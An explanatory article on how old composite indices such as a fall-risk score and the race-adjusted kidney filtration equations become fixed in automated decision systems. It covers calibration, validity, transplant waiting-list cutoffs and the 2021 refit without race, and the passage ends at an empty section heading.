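# Decades-old composite indices in automated decision systems

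## What a composite index is and how it becomes fixed in automated decisions

A composite index is a single number that a fixed formula computes from several measurements. Body mass index combines height and weight, the heat index combines temperature and humidity, and a credit score combines many entries from a borrower's credit file. Doctors, lenders, insurers and weather services rely on these numbers to decide who gets a drug, a loan or a warning. Many of the formulas are decades old, and their makers fitted them to small or narrow sets of data. Automated decision systems are software that makes or largely determines decisions by applying a rule or model to data. They now apply the same formulas to millions of people, often without anyone looking at the individual results.

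Turning several measurements into one always takes a judgement about how much each should count. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for statisticians who rank countries, defines a composite indicator as individual indicators compiled into one index "on the basis of an underlying model", and adds that building one is closer to a craft than to the application of agreed scientific rules. It also describes a long-running disagreement between statisticians who think a summary figure captures something real and gets policy makers' attention, and others who would stop at the list of separate indicators because they regard the weights as arbitrary. A lender or a transplant programme can't stop at the list because it has to make a yes-or-no decision.

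### A small invented index

Suppose a city health department sends nurses to the homes of older people who are likely to have a serious fall, and picks them with this invented index:

S = 0.01 × (age − 60) + 0.10 × (falls in the past year)

A 75-year-old who fell twice last year scores 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. The department sends a nurse to anyone who scores 0.30 or more, so this person gets a visit. A neighbour of the same age who fell once scores 0.25 and doesn't get one.

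The index can be written in general as S = f(x; w), where x is the inputs (age and falls), w is the coefficients (0.01 and 0.10), and f is the way the formula combines them. The coefficients are fixed numbers that set how much each input counts. The decision rule is "act if S passes c", where c is the cutoff, the index value at which the decision changes.

Suppose researchers fitted the two coefficients in 1985 to the records of 400 patients, aged 60 to 80, at one city clinic. Those patients are the derivation population, the people whose data went into building the index. The researchers used hospital admissions over the following year to identify who went on to fall. Admissions are their reference standard, the more direct measurement or observed outcome against which anyone can check the index. The construct is what the department cares about, which is a person's risk of a serious fall.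 Nobody can observe that risk, and admissions, like the index, are an imperfect substitute for it because they miss anyone who breaks a wrist and never goes to hospital.

### Measurement as a model with assumptions

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply the social scientist's account of this gap to software. People who want a number for socioeconomic status or the risk of reoffending have to infer it from things they can observe. They do this through a measurement model, which is a statistical statement of how those observations relate to the construct. Every such model contains assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the known harms of decision software to a mismatch between the construct and the formula used to measure it.

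Even measuring height requires assumptions. If h is a person's true height and ĥₙ is the nth reading from a ruler, the usual model is ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where the errors εₙ average out to zero, so the mean of many readings converges on h. This model fails for heights that people report on dating websites. Men overstate their height more often than women and by a larger amount, so the errors don't average out to zero and they differ by sex.

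The same kind of error has cost people money. The software behind Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, added up the wages paid into a claimant's account within a rolling one-month window. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and got a smaller benefit. In American health care, several models selected patients for extra support by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs follow needs. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that Black patients had lower costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, so a model that predicted costs very accurately could still select too few of them. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

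Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a measurement's reliability from its construct validity. A measurement is reliable to the extent that similar inputs give similar outputs on different occasions. It has construct validity to the extent that its outputs mean what its users take them to mean. A teacher-rating model gave one experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is a failure of reliability. A fixed formula is reliable almost by default, because the same age and the same number of falls will give 0.35 today and in thirty years. This reliability is not evidence of validity, though it is easy to mistake for it.

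Construct validity has seven aspects in their scheme, all of them matters of degree.

| Aspect | What it requires | In the fall index |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Scores look plausible | Older people and people who have fallen score higher |
| Content | The formula covers the construct, and only that | Eyesight, medication and stairs are missing |
| Convergent | Scores agree with validated measures of the same construct | Scores should rise as results on a balance test get worse |
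| Discriminant | Scores don't pick up other constructs | Scores shouldn't depend on how readily someone admits to a fall |
| Predictive | Scores predict related facts outside the formula | High scorers should have more hip fractures |
| Hypothesis | Scores support what researchers already believe about the construct | Scores should drop after training that prevents falls |
| Consequential | The effects of using the scores are acceptable | People may hide falls if a high score raises their insurance premium |

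Agreement between two measures is weak evidence on its own that either is valid, because the second may share the limits of the first. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) pass on this warning in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. Two courtroom risk scores that both count arrests in place of crimes will agree even where both are wrong. Validity also depends on how an index is used, a point that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. The fall index might be good enough for sending out nurses but unfit for pricing insurance.

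### Calibration and ranking

For an index that predicts an outcome, the basic check is calibration, the agreement between the index and what people then observe. Let Y be 1 if a person has a serious fall within the year and 0 if not, and let G be the person's group. The index is calibrated within group g if

E[Y | S = s, G = g] = s

for every score s. In words: take everyone in the group who scored 0.30, and 30% of them should fall. When the index estimates a quantity, such as kidney function, Y is the direct measurement and the equation stays the same.

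The condition on G matters because errors in different groups can cancel. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all score 0.30, and 20 of the men and 40 of the women fall. The overall rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, so the index looks perfectly calibrated even though it overestimates the risk for men and underestimates it for women. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) expresses the requirement differently. If a score is calibrated in every group, knowing a person's group adds nothing to the forecast once the score is known. In this example, knowing a person's sex changes the forecast from 30% to 20% for a man or 40% for a woman.

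How well an index ranks people is a separate matter. Statisticians usually measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Halving both coefficients in the fall index leaves everyone in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But the 75-year-old with two falls now scores 0.175, which is too low to trigger a nurse's visit.

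*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 2 million British patients that compared two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. Their AUCs, which measure how well a formula ranks patients by risk, were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. At the customary cutoff of 20%, though, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham, despite its slightly higher AUC, would select 206 because it overestimated risk. The paper also reports that researchers check calibration far less often than ranking, so later users often have only a published AUC by which to judge a formula.

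### Where error enters

Error in a composite index can come from a coefficient, the cutoff, the range of conditions the data covered, the information in the inputs, or the choice of what counts as normal.

A coefficient may be wrong for some of the people it applies to, or missing altogether. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, without regard to sex. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 in Broward County, Florida, reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Adding a term for a group does not guarantee accuracy either, as the kidney equation that multiplied results for Black patients shows.

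The cutoff mixes a statistical estimate with a policy choice. In the simplest case, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, the right cutoff is where the benefit of acting on one more person equals the cost. That point moves when treatments, prices or staffing change. If the department chose 0.30 because it had enough nurses in 1985 to visit everyone above that score, the cutoff still reflects that year's staffing. Errors also matter most near the cutoff. An error of 0.05 can change the decision for a person at 0.28 but not for a person at 0.70.

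A formula still returns a number for people outside the range of its data. The fall index gives a 98-year-old who has never fallen 0.38, which is enough to earn a visit on age alone. It gives a 45-year-old −0.15, though a risk cannot be negative. The 1985 data included nobody of either age. Formulas are also used outside the place and period their data came from. Researchers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System on 452 Ohio defendants, and by 2018 jurisdictions across the United States were using it. A later tool, the Public Safety Assessment, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Even a large sample from several places does not guarantee accurate estimates elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it overestimated risk,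 and its estimates were too extreme at both ends. Refitting the model, which means re-estimating its coefficients on new data, improved the match between estimates and outcomes.

A calibration check won't catch the harm done when a score leaves out relevant information. Two 75-year-olds with one fall each both score 0.25, even if one of them is nearly blind. The score can be right on average for such pairs but wrong for each person. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a lender could exploit this by estimating risk from zip code alone in a city where Black applicants tend to live in areas with high default rates. If Black and white applicants within each area default equally often, the scores are perfectly calibrated by race, yet the bank can still turn away nearly all Black applicants, including those whose income and credit history would have qualified them for a loan. The same input can also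 carry different information for different people. Care-home staff may log every fall, while someone who lives alone reports the ones they remember.

Finally, many indices express a result relative to a reference value that somebody has to choose. Suppose the department divides each score by the average for the person's age and district. In a district with broken pavements, where everyone falls a lot, a person at high risk scores 1.0, "normal", and gets no nurse. The teacher-rating software EVAAS, which many American school districts use, places each teacher at the state or district average until the evidence supports a different rating. Such a choice may be reasonable, but it seldom appears next to the score.

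### From a research paper to other people's models

An index usually becomes permanent in small steps, each sensible to the people who take it. The researchers publish the fall index with a description of their 400 patients. A guideline committee needs something clinics can use, so it recommends the formula and the cutoff of 0.30 but leaves out the description of the patients. A software company then builds the formula into its records system as a default, so the score appears on screen without anyone requesting it. Next an insurer prints a table of premiums by score, or the city writes "0.30 or above" into its rules on who qualifies for home help. From then on, changing a coefficient changes what people pay or can claim, and everyone moved across the cutoff (a reclassification) has a reason to welcome or fight the change.

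In the last step, which is the hardest to undo, other teams use the score as an input to their own models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes two problems this causes. Some of these teams are "undeclared consumers", whom the owners of the original score don't know about. And a model that learns from a miscalibrated input tends to fit itself to the miscalibration. For example, a hospital might train a model to plan its beds, using the fall index as one input. Women with a score of 0.30 really have a risk of 0.40, so the hospital's model learns to add 0.10 for women. When the health department corrects the index and gives those women 0.40, the hospital's model still adds 0.10 and plans for 0.50, so the correction makes the hospital's forecast worse.

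Sculley and colleagues warn that stacking several models in this way can create an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one part more accurate harms the whole system. A common protection is to keep using a frozen copy of the old input until someone has vetted the new one. This works, but it keeps the old formula in service for longer.

### The person who might have noticed

Before automation, a person applied the formula and made the decision. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this changed in the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once knew many of their applicants, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and telephoned students to ask how they were doing. From the mid-1960s the office used computers, at first only to store files and print decisions. As the computers took over more functions, the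 office had to formalise more of its assessment. In agencies that have fully automated their decisions, discretion has passed from officials who met applicants to system analysts and software designers who have no contact with them.

Officials were sometimes unfair when they decided by their own discretion. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a student whom he had seen arrive by car. But a person who sees both the score and the case can notice when the score doesn't fit. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention, only as an anecdote, that some judges rightly discount COMPAS scores for women in their heads.

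Better evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate, but the fault fed wrong inputs into some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The outcomes supported these decisions, as the county went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, against 15% of the others. Staff were worse at catching overstated scores, except at the very top of the scale.

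The result applies only partly to old indices. The hotline staff were able to catch faulty inputs because they still had the original records and had learned the job without a score. A wrong coefficient can't be detected from an individual file. Someone has to compare many scores with many outcomes, which no single clinician or officer is in a position to do. De-Arteaga and colleagues also leave open whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. When an index has been in the software for thirty years, hardly anyone using it has ever worked without it.

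## The kidney equation that multiplied results for Black patients

For about two decades, most American laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that raised the result by 16% to 21% if the patient's record listed them as Black. A higher result means healthier kidneys, so a Black patient could look healthier than a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result. The multiplier was added because it reduced the average error in the data used to fit the formula, but it could also delay a Black patient's placement on the transplant waiting list.

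### Estimating filtration from creatinine

The equation estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Doctors express it in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres, so they can compare people of different sizes. *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values* (Levey, Coresh and colleagues, 2006) gives a normal value of about 130 for healthy young men and 120 for young women, falling by about 1 a year after the age of 40. To measure GFR directly, a clinic gives the patient a substance that the kidneys filter out, such as iothalamate, and tracks how fast it leaves the body. Researchers use this as the reference standard, but it is too slow and expensive for routine care, so doctors nearly always estimate GFR from creatinine instead.

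Creatinine is a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. The body makes it at a fairly steady rate and the kidneys filter it out, so its level in the blood settles where removal matches production:

P = (G − S − E) / GFR

Here P is the concentration of creatinine in the blood, G is the rate at which the body produces it, S is the amount the kidneys remove by secretion (which is separate from filtering), and E is the amount that leaves in other ways, such as through the gut. If GFR halves and the numerator stays the same, the creatinine level doubles, which is why the test works.

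People differ in what Nguyen and Bandaru (2025), in *Importance of Creatinine Generation Rate in Estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate*, call the "net" creatinine generation rate. More muscle or a diet heavy in cooked meat raises it, and muscle wasting lowers it. Two people with the same creatinine level can therefore have quite different GFRs. Estimating equations don't have this rate as an input, so they use age and sex as rough substitutes. The multiplier for Black patients was another such substitute.

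### Where the multiplier came from

The Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study was a trial of low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control in people with chronic kidney disease. Its staff measured GFR in 1,628 patients before the treatments began. *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999) describes how researchers turned those measurements into a formula. They fitted it to 1,070 patients chosen at random and tested it on the other 558. The method was stepwise regression, which adds or drops candidate inputs according to how much they improve the fit. Six inputs stayed in. Restated in 2006 for standardised laboratory tests, the formula is:

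GFR = 161.5 × Scr^−0.999 × age^−0.176 × SUN^−0.17 × albumin^0.318 × 0.762 [if female] × 1.18 [if Black]

Scr is creatinine in the blood and SUN is urea nitrogen, another waste product, both in mg/dL. Albumin is a blood protein, in g/dL. Laboratories adopted a simpler version with four inputs:

GFR = 175 × Scr^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 [if female] × 1.212 [if Black]

The multiplier came straight out of the regression, which is a straight line in logarithms:

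log GFR = b₀ + b₁ log Scr + b₂ log age + b₃ (female) + b₄ (Black)

The last coefficient, b₄, is the average gap in log GFR between Black patients and others with the same creatinine, age and sex. It came to about 0.19. Since e^0.19 is about 1.21, Black participants had a measured GFR about 21% higher than the other inputs would predict. This figure is the difference that the other inputs left unexplained, and nobody calculated it from muscle or any other feature of the body. It therefore depends on which inputs the equation includes, and is 18% when they include urea and albumin.

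Of the 1,628 patients, 197 were African American. Levey and colleagues acknowledge that study staff assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria, "probably by examination of skin color". This may have mattered less than it sounds. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023), which defends the multiplier, cites transplant records in which staff's judgement matched the patient's own description for 98.6% of Black patients. The narrow derivation population was a bigger weakness. All the patients had chronic kidney disease, only 6% had diabetes, and just 34 had a GFR of 90 or more, but laboratories then applied the formula to anyone who had a creatinine test.

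In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group set up by the US National Institutes of Health, published a replacement:

GFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

The value of κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The min and max terms give the curve two slopes, because creatinine is a weaker guide to GFR when its level is low. This largely corrected the main fault of the MDRD equation, which underestimated GFR in people with healthy kidneys. Among patients with estimates of 60 or more, the median underestimate fell from 10.6 to 3.5. The group calculated that the new formula also reduced the number of American adults classified as having chronic kidney disease by about 3 million.

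The new equation was based on data from 8,254 people in ten studies, about 2,600 of them Black. The group kept race in every candidate model, along with creatinine, age and sex, as in the MDRD equation, and tested only extra inputs such as weight and diabetes. Keeping the same inputs meant laboratories could switch formulas without collecting new information.

The multiplier of 1.159 may also partly reflect differences between the ten pooled studies, because the regression did not adjust for which study a person came from. Black and non-Black participants came from different mixes of studies. Prospective kidney donors made up 17% of the non-Black participants but under 3% of the Black participants, and average measured GFR was 73 among non-Black participants and 56 among Black participants. The research group looked for effects of these differences but acknowledged that it could not rule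 them out.

### The muscle explanation and its problems

The CKD-EPI group described age, sex and race as proxies for factors other than filtration that affect creatinine, and noted that all three are associated with muscle mass. The argument is that Black Americans have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine, which would mean their kidneys filter faster than those of non-Black patients with the same creatinine level.

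Some evidence supports this. Williams cites a national survey in which muscle mass averaged 11% higher among Black than white Americans. He also describes a French study by Stehlé and colleagues, who used CT scans to measure lower-back muscles. The cross-section was 193 cm² in Black men and 173 cm² in white men, and adjusting for it removed nearly all of the difference in creatinine. The samples were modest in size.

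Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, tested the muscle explanation on 1,248 Americans with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. They had measurements of each participant's GFR, body composition and 24-hour urinary creatinine. At the same blood creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had a measured GFR 12.8% higher than the others. If muscle caused the gap, adjusting for it should have nearly eliminated the difference. Adding fat-free mass to the model reduced the gap only to 12.4%, adding urinary creatinine reduced it to 10.7%, and a model with several such measures left 8.7%, about two thirds of the original gap.

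Williams objects that bioimpedance, which estimates muscle from the body's resistance to a small electric current, is too inaccurate to remove all of muscle's effect. The objection is fair, and it also applies to 24-hour urine collections, which are notoriously hard to do properly. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a British study, cites a conflicting analysis of the same group of patients, in which accounting for body composition cut the ethnicity term from 20% to 3.3%.

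Dialysis patients offer another test, because their own kidneys remove little creatinine. Researchers quoted in HealthDay's *Serum creatinine higher in blacks than others on dialysis* examined whether body composition explained the whole racial difference in these patients, and concluded that something besides muscle contributed. A later study of 501 dialysis patients found that creatinine was higher than in non-Hispanic white patients by 1.68 mg/dL in Black patients, 1.61 in Asian patients and 0.83 in Hispanic patients. Adjusting for the water inside cells, a proxy for muscle, did not remove these gaps. The review *The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function* treats these figures as a reason to doubt that muscle is the whole cause.

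The figure for Asian patients is hard to reconcile with the equations, which put Asian and white patients in the same category. Only 100 of the 8,254 people whose data were used to develop the CKD-EPI equation were Asian, so the data were very unlikely to reveal a difference between the two groups.

The multiplier also fails outside the United States. *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations in Congolese healthy adults* compared the formulas with measured GFR in 93 people in Kinshasa. Measured GFR averaged 92.0, while the MDRD equation averaged 87.2 without the multiplier and 105.5 with it. According to *An overview of tenofovir and renal disease for the HIV-treating clinician*, the adjustment makes estimates worse in sub-Saharan Africa generally. Williams replies that creatinine needs no correction in people in Ghana and South Africa because they average about 47 kg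 of fat-free mass, compared with 58.6 kg for Black Americans. That may well explain the Kinshasa result. But if so, the multiplier is also wrong for a recent immigrant from Ghana at a clinic in Chicago, whose record would list the same race as a Black American's.

The American data leave little doubt that the difference in creatinine is real, whatever its cause. Hsu and colleagues also measured cystatin C, a blood protein that the kidneys filter. At the same measured GFR, its level was nearly identical in Black and non-Black participants. The multiplier therefore compensated for something specific to creatinine, and an equation based on cystatin C did not need one.

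### From the laboratory computer to the waiting list

Guidelines advised laboratories to calculate an estimated GFR whenever they measured creatinine, and by 2009 most did. Doctors received the calculated estimate with the blood results. Williams reports that more than 65% of North American laboratories used the MDRD equation. The College of American Pathologists (2021) states in *Eliminating Race from Equations for Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR)* that its accreditation programme requires laboratories to review their calculated results every two years but does not specify which equation they should use.

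Doctors and pharmacists continued to set drug doses with the even older Cockcroft–Gault equation of 1976, because many drug studies had used it. When laboratories standardised their creatinine tests, Levey and colleagues could restate the MDRD equation by retesting the study's samples. They could not do this for Cockcroft–Gault because the original samples were not available.

International guidelines tie several decisions to fixed values of GFR, which Williams lists.

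| GFR | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Below 60 for three months | Diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, further tests and treatment |
| 45–59, 30–44, 15–29, below 15 | Stages 3a, 3b, 4 and 5 of the disease |
| Below 30 | Referral to a kidney specialist |
| 20 or below | Eligibility for the transplant waiting list before dialysis |

The cutoff of 20 mattered in the United States because waiting time counts towards a patient's priority for a kidney. Under the rules of the national transplant network, OPTN, an adult could start building up waiting time either by beginning dialysis or by reaching a GFR of 20 or below. Hospitals could use an equation with or without the race term. OPTN also used estimated GFR in other rules, including those for who can receive a liver and a kidney together.

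Take a man of 55 with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL. In the 2009 equation κ is 0.9, so Scr/κ is 4 and the min term equals 1. His result is:

141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^55 = 141 × 0.1871 × 0.6795 = 17.93

In the United States, adults can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is 20 mL/min/1.73 m² or lower. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation gives a 55-year-old man with a serum creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL an eGFR of 17.93, so he qualifies. If his record lists him as Black, the laboratory computer multiplies 17.93 by 1.159, which gives 20.8, so he doesn't qualify. The equation without race that CKD-EPI published in 2021 gives him 142 × (3.6/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^55 = 19.1, so he qualifies whatever his race.

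| Equation | Not recorded as Black | Recorded as Black |
|---|---|---|
| MDRD, four inputs | 17.7 | 21.4 |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 17.9 | 20.8 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Under the 2009 equation, a 55-year-old man reached the cutoff at a creatinine of about 3.29 mg/dL, or about 3.72 if his record listed him as Black. When a Black man's estimate without the multiplier reached 20, his estimate with it was still 23.2. If that higher estimate then fell by 3 a year, he would start to build up waiting time about 13 months later than a white man with identical blood tests.

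### The case for the multiplier

The arithmetic does not prove that the laboratory wronged this man. If his measured GFR is really 20.8, the multiplied result is correct, and a white man with the same measured GFR wouldn't qualify either. This is the core of Williams's defence. The cutoffs refer to kidney function, and two patients with equal creatinine don't necessarily have equal kidney function.

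In the study data, the multiplier brought estimates closer to measured values. Hsu and colleagues fitted creatinine equations with and without race. Including race reduced the median underestimate for Black participants from 4.0 to 1.1 and raised the share of their estimates within 10% of the measured value from 31% to 42%. The CKD-EPI group later checked its 2009 equation on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, and found that it overestimated GFR in Black participants by a median of 3.7. Deleting the multiplier and changing nothing else worsened calibration for this group, with the equation now underestimating their GFR by a median of 7.1.

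An estimate that is too low can also hurt a patient. A doctor may stop metformin, a common diabetes drug, or refuse a scan that needs contrast dye, or prescribe too small a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. Hsu and colleagues considered a difference of 12.8% large enough to affect these decisions and the decision to start dialysis. They opposed removing race from equations based on creatinine, and recommended cystatin C as the way to estimate kidney function without race. The problem is difficult partly because the same estimate is used for decisions with opposite risks. The multiplier might deprive the man of 55 of a year of waiting time, but earlier in his disease it might have kept him on a drug he needed.

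### Right on average, wrong for the patient

A multiplier for a group can correct the group's average error, but it changes every member's estimate by the same proportion. A patient's measured GFR equals the estimate multiplied by e^u, where u is that patient's own error. Fitting a race term brings the average of u close to zero among Black patients in the study data, but does little to reduce how much u varies between patients. Hsu and colleagues found that 86% of Black participants' estimates were within 30% of the measured value, whether or not the equation included race.

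An estimated GFR can be within 30% of the measured value and still be on the wrong side of a cutoff. An estimate of 20.8, for example, is within 30% of any measured GFR from 16.0 to 29.7. When the CKD-EPI group tested its 2009 equation on new patients, about one in five estimates below 60 differed from the measured value by more than 30%. The equation placed 473 patients in the range from 15 to 29, but when their GFR was measured directly, 307 were in that range, 115 were above it and 51 were below it. The College of American Pathologists advises caution with results near fixed decision points for this reason.

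Muscle accounts for some of this variation. *How unmeasured muscle mass affects estimated GFR and diagnostic inaccuracy* divided patients into four groups by muscle mass and found that each group had its own curve when creatinine was plotted against measured GFR. A race term can't place a patient on the right curve. A Black woman who has lost muscle through long illness produces little creatinine, so the equation already overestimates her GFR, and the multiplier then adds another 16%. For a heavily muscled white man, the equation underestimates his GFR and applies no correction. Researchers could measure each patient's muscle and adjust creatinine for it, but *Lean Mass Index Adjustment of eGFR Strengthens Associations with Cardiometabolic Risk Factors* notes that few have published attempts to do so.

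The equation also has no intermediate value for people of mixed ancestry. Williams plays this down because only 1.8% of the US population identified in the 2020 census as Black in combination with another race. That is still about 6 million people, and each person's estimate changes by a sixth depending on how their race is recorded.

Even the group averages are uncertain near the transplant cutoff. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the CKD-EPI group's later check had a measured GFR below 30. The overestimate of 3.7 with the multiplier and the underestimate of 7.1 without it come almost entirely from people with much healthier kidneys than patients about to join the waiting list. The data used to build the 2009 equation included 513 Black participants below 30, but testing a formula on the data used to build it is a weak test of how accurate it will be for new patients.

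## Replacing the kidney equation and restoring lost waiting time

Some American hospitals kept the 2009 equation but dropped the multiplier before a replacement was available. Other hospitals kept the multiplier, so a Black patient who changed hospitals could appear to lose or gain about 15% of their kidney function. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation (NKF), a patient organisation, and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN), which represents kidney specialists, set up a joint task force to settle on one method for the whole country.

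### Choosing among 26 methods

*A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022) reports that over ten months the task force listed 26 ways of estimating GFR, some using race and some not, and cut the list to five by consensus. It compared these five on the availability of the laboratory test, the difficulty of switching, the diversity of the people whose data went into the equation, accuracy against measured GFR, the consequences for care and research, and what the method would mean for patients. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the task force also heard testimony from patients and trainees, and some of the concerns people raised were about drug doses and patients who identify as multiracial.

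In September 2021 the task force recommended that every American laboratory switch at once to a version of the CKD-EPI equation refitted without race. It also called for research into new markers and much wider use of cystatin C, a blood protein whose level hardly differs by race at the same GFR. Cynthia Delgado, who co-chaired the task force, and her colleagues acknowledge that creatinine and cystatin C together are more accurate than either alone. The creatinine equation became the standard first test largely because every laboratory could run it immediately. In the two societies' announcement, *National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way* (2021), Delgado said that the approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor". Four members of the task force, including its other co-chair, Neil Powe, disclosed that they had also worked on the new equation.

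### The same data without the race term

The CKD-EPI group did not recruit new patients for the refit. It took the data behind the 2009 equation and ran the same regression without the race term:

GFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

The value of κ is unchanged, and α is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

Deleting the multiplier from the old equation applies the non-Black curve to everyone. Refitting the equation without a race term produces a curve between the two old ones. Let g be the gap in log GFR between Black participants and others with the same creatinine, age and sex, and let p be the Black share of the data. The refitted curve lies about p × g above the non-Black curve and (1 − p) × g below the Black one. Here g is log 1.159, or 0.148, and p is 0.315, so the distances are 0.047 and 0.101. Estimates should therefore rise by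 about 5% for non-Black patients and fall by about 10% for Black patients. The actual shifts vary a little because the other coefficients changed too. For a man of 50 with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the old equation estimated his GFR at 70.1, or 81.2 if his record listed him as Black, and the new one gives 73.7 in both cases.

The two distances add up to g for any value of p. The CKD-EPI group checked this by reweighting the data so that the Black share ranged from 0 to 100%. Each group's error changed, but the difference between the two errors did not, so refitting the equation can only change how the error is divided between the groups.

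The researchers then tested the new equations on the same 4,050 people they had used to check the old one. The table gives the median error in estimated GFR for each group, in mL/min/1.73 m².

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
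| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |
| 2012, cystatin C alone | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low |

The 2021 creatinine equation splits the error almost evenly between Black participants and everyone else, which is what the task force meant by consequences that "do not disproportionately affect any one group". But the two groups' errors are now 7.6 apart, compared with 3.2 under the old equation, so the new equation is worse if the test is calibration within groups. The groups are closer together on large errors. The share of estimates within 30% of the measured value rose from 85.1% to 87.2% for Black participants and fell from 89.5% to 86.5% for everyone else.

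### The Mayo Clinic comparison

A larger test at the Mayo Clinic included 33,889 patients whose doctors had ordered a direct measurement of GFR. The new equation's estimates were too low by a median of 6.1 for Black patients and less than 0.2 for the others. The 2009 equation with its multiplier had been too low by 1.3 for Black patients and 3.1 for the others. This time both equations underestimated GFR for both groups, but the gap between the groups' errors again widened, from about 1.8 to 5.9.

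The choice of measuring method may explain part of the disagreement. Clinics measure GFR with different substances and procedures, which don't give identical results. When the CKD-EPI group adjusted for such differences in its own test data, the 2009 equation no longer overestimated GFR for Black participants but underestimated it for the others, and the gap between the two groups' errors stayed the same. Whether an equation is "too high" for a group therefore depends partly on the reference standard, so the gap between groups is the more robust finding.

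The Mayo data also cover the region near the transplant cutoff, where the CKD-EPI group had tested its equations on very few Black patients. The researchers calculated the net reclassification improvement, which is the share of patients whom a new formula moves to the correct side of a cutoff minus the share it moves to the wrong side. Among patients with a measured GFR below 20, which is low enough for the waiting list, it was +6.4% for Black patients and −5.1% for others, so the new equation correctly identified more of the Black patients and fewer of the others. The figure for Black patients is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 12.4%.

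Men aged 55 illustrate the same trade-off. Under the 2021 equation, they all reach an estimate of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.47. The old threshold was 3.72 for Black men and 3.29 for other men, so Black men of that age now qualify sooner, while other men have to be slightly sicker than before.

### What cystatin C adds

Adding cystatin C reduces the gap between the groups to 3.0 and also improves estimates for individuals. With both markers, about 91% of estimates in each group came within 30% of the measured value. The share of Black participants placed in the correct disease stage rose from 61.8% to 68.4%, and the share of others from 66.7% to 70.2%. Muscle and diet distort creatinine, while cystatin C has its own sources of error, so an equation that uses both can partly average out the errors.

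Cystatin C alone is no more accurate overall than creatinine. It nearly removes the difference between groups, but only 84.6% of estimates for Black participants and 88.9% for the others came within 30% of measured kidney function. The test is also relatively expensive, and many laboratories don't offer it. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* gives this as the reason the American societies chose creatinine for routine use.

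### Changing the laboratory software

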